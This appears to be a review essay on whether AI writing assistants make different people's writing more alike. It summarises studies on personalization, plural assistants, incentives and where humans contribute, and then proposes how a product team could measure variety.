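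Preserving variety may reduce quality only slightly in practice. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its training method raised both quality scores and variety on several creative tasks. The method also has a setting for how much quality to trade for variety.

This kind of training makes it more likely that two people who make the same request will see different wording. Making a menu of replies more varied, by contrast, gives one user more choice but can leave everyone with the same menu. Even with this training, people's letters could end up as similar as before if they accept the common openings and reject the rare ones.

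### Fitting suggestions to one writer

Google's Smart Compose gives some weight to phrases each user has written before. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing an email assistant that learns from a writer's corrections. When someone changes the generated text, the system saves the original, the revision and the writer's reason, and can later offer the same kind of change with one click. Users can also save what they specified for a successful email, such as how well they know the recipient, and reuse it for similar people or situations.

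Sixteen people, mostly students and early-career professionals, tested PersonaMail. Each wrote one email with Google's Gemini chatbot and Gmail, and then three with PersonaMail, which used the same language model. They gave PersonaMail's first draft an average rating of 5.8 out of 7 and Gemini's 4.3. The Gemini email took about 15 minutes and the first PersonaMail email about 18, but the later PersonaMail emails took about 9. Everyone used the two systems in the same order and the three PersonaMail tasks were deliberately similar, so practice may explain part of the later speedup.

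Participants accepted 89 percent of the one-click corrections and 94 percent of the other changes they tried from the system's options. Such high acceptance does not necessarily mean that people's emails became more alike. In the four-word model, offering each writer their own word gives 100 percent acceptance without changing the chance of a match. But Yao and colleagues did not report how similar different people's emails were, and some of the saved corrections, such as "remove the pleasantries" and "don't be too humble", could have come from almost anyone. If most users teach their assistants the same corrections, their emails could converge on a blunter style.

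Personalization could also hold writers to their past habits. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that has other models rephrase paragraphs a person has already written. It then trains a small add-on to a language model, separately for each user, to turn the machine versions back into the originals, so it learns the choices that recur in the person's old documents. A student whose early essays were full of hedges might keep getting hedged sentences after becoming more confident.

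Such a system might keep people different from one another while making each person's writing more uniform. Suppose one writer's formality is 8 in letters to a landlord and 2 in messages to friends, and another's is 9 and 5. Assistants that aimed for each writer's average would give them 5 and 7. The two writers would still differ, but each would write to a landlord and a friend with the same formality. PersonaMail partly guards against this by saving choices for particular kinds of recipients. But its test sessions lasted about two hours, too short to show whether anyone's style had stopped changing.

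### Changing how people work with an assistant

If using one assistant makes people's ideas more alike, using two that give different kinds of advice might do so less. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) asked people to write an argumentative essay and a creative one, either alone, with Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. When people had both, each chatbot gave a different kind of advice. On the argumentative essay, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. Each comment was limited to 50 words. The researchers recruited 419 people and analyzed data from 247, excluding those who failed an attention check or wrote too little.

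The researchers used a language model to extract each essay's key points, then compared the points' embeddings. The average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Compared with writing alone, the increase was statistically significant with one assistant (p = 0.033) but not detectable with two (p = 0.95). Designers also need to know whether two assistants preserve more variety than one. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065), although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. Essays written with one or two assistants were better than those written alone, and their quality did not differ significantly between one assistant and two. People with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

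The published test statistics imply that about half of the 247 people wrote alone. If the researchers assigned people evenly, they must have excluded far more of the people with assistants, and those who remained may have been unusually careful. The experiment also can't show whether the second model or the division of roles made the difference.

People's reasons for writing also matter. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* found that people rewarded for originality wrote more diverse texts with AI than people rewarded for technical quality. That result comes mainly from the second of its two experiments, in which 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Among the half who had a chatbot, the originality reward made pitches significantly more diverse on six of seven embedding measures. In the first experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and the corresponding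 differences were not statistically significant.

On one measure, using the chatbot raised the similarity of the pitches by 0.117 when the reward was for quality and by 0.030 when it was for originality. The originality reward therefore offset about 74 percent of the increase, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 39 to 109 percent. For the stories, the estimated offset was 30 percent, but the interval included zero and negative values.

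A language model graded the pitches written for originality somewhat lower on technical quality. Weaker writing doesn't seem to explain the variety, because pitches with the same quality score were still more diverse under the originality reward. Part of the difference in variety may come from the other reward, which favored pitches that covered the important product facts and so gave people a reason to repeat the same details. Teachers and employers can choose what writers are rewarded for, but makers of writing assistants usually can't.

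The stage at which a person contributes may matter more than how much they do. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* studied 427 versions of stories and involved 333 people. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. People did every task for some stories, GPT-4 Turbo did every task for others, and for the rest a person took over one kind of task from the model. Diversity, measured as one minus a story's average similarity to others written from the same prompt, averaged 0.53 for the all-human stories and 0.19 for the all-AI ones.

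| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Wrote the plan | 0.358 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.278 |
| Reviewed the story, twice | 0.214 |
| Revised the story, twice | 0.401 |

(The paper's text gives the 0.401 to reviewing, evidently a misprint, since it also gives 0.214 for reviewing.)

Human reviewers had no detectable effect on diversity, presumably because the model could ignore their advice or follow it in its usual way. People's drafts were at first about as varied as drafts the model wrote from people's plans, but they lost more of their variety when the model revised them. The difference in diversity between having people plan and having them revise was not significant (p = 0.06), and the revisers had two turns while the planners had one. Independent raters gave the stories that people had revised the lowest average score for creativity, 4.54 out of 7, but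 the four arrangements did not differ significantly, so it is uncertain whether having people revise lowers quality.

With a "rewrite" button, the person writes first and the model revises last. In this experiment, that order eroded people's drafts. An editor could instead have writers note their main points before it shows any suggestions, or let them make the last revision. Revising last helps only if writers use the chance to change the text. The people who revised stories often removed or transformed parts of the plot, but Baumler and colleagues' participants, who also made the final edits, kept much of the model's style.

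### How a product team could measure variety

Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users version A and others version B and compare an average such as acceptance per user. Suppose version A shows each job applicant one of ten opening sentences at random, while version B shows everyone the same one. If 30 percent of applicants accept the suggestion in either version, the test shows no difference. But the chance that two applicants have both accepted the same opening is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.9 percent with version A and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent with version B. If acceptance were 31 percent with version B, the team would release version B.

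Adding more users would make the measurement of acceptance more precise but would still miss the loss of variety, because each user's record shows only whether that person accepted a sentence. The repetition can be seen only by comparing texts from different users.

A better test would randomly assign whole workplaces to the current assistant, a version trained on a different target, spelling correction only, or no suggestions. Comparing the two assistants would show whether the target matters, and comparing spelling correction with no suggestions would show how much of the added similarity comes from corrections that few readers would mind. Assigning users individually could hide part of the assistant's effect, because people who email one another may pick up one another's phrases.

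The team could ask volunteers in every group to write about the same few situations, such as declining an invitation or asking for a refund, so that differences in topic don't distort the comparison. This would also avoid reading anyone's private mail. For each situation, the team would calculate the average similarity between different users' texts in each group, with separate measures for meaning, style and shared phrases. Readers should see the texts in batches as well as one at a time, so they can notice repetition.

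The number of pairs can make the results look more certain than they are, because one unusual writer among a thousand appears in 999 pairs. The incentive study dealt with this by leaving out one participant at a time and measuring how much the average changed. Kumar and colleagues used a shuffling test like Padmakumar and He's. If the team assigns whole workplaces, it should also leave out or shuffle whole workplaces.

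An average over all pairs also gives small language groups very little weight. If 5 percent of users grew up speaking Hindi, two randomly chosen users will both come from that group about 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Their writing could change completely without much effect on the overall figure. The team would need to recruit extra people from small groups, identified by the languages users choose to report, and publish separate results for each group. It should also compare each group's assisted texts with the other groups' unassisted ones, to see which group's writing has moved toward the others'.

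The volunteers would write before the test begins and again after one, three and six months. At each point, people with an assistant would write some texts with suggestions and some without. If the texts they wrote without suggestions also became more alike, compared with those of people who never had suggestions, the assistant would have changed their habits as well as their documents. The team should keep following people who stop using the assistant and count them in their original group, because the people the suggestions suit least will probably quit first.

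The team could use the same schedule to test whether personalization holds writers to their past habits. They would add a group with a personalized assistant and compare each person's later texts with their earlier ones. If this group's writing changed less over six months than the writing of people without suggestions, personalization would probably be keeping them in their old habits.
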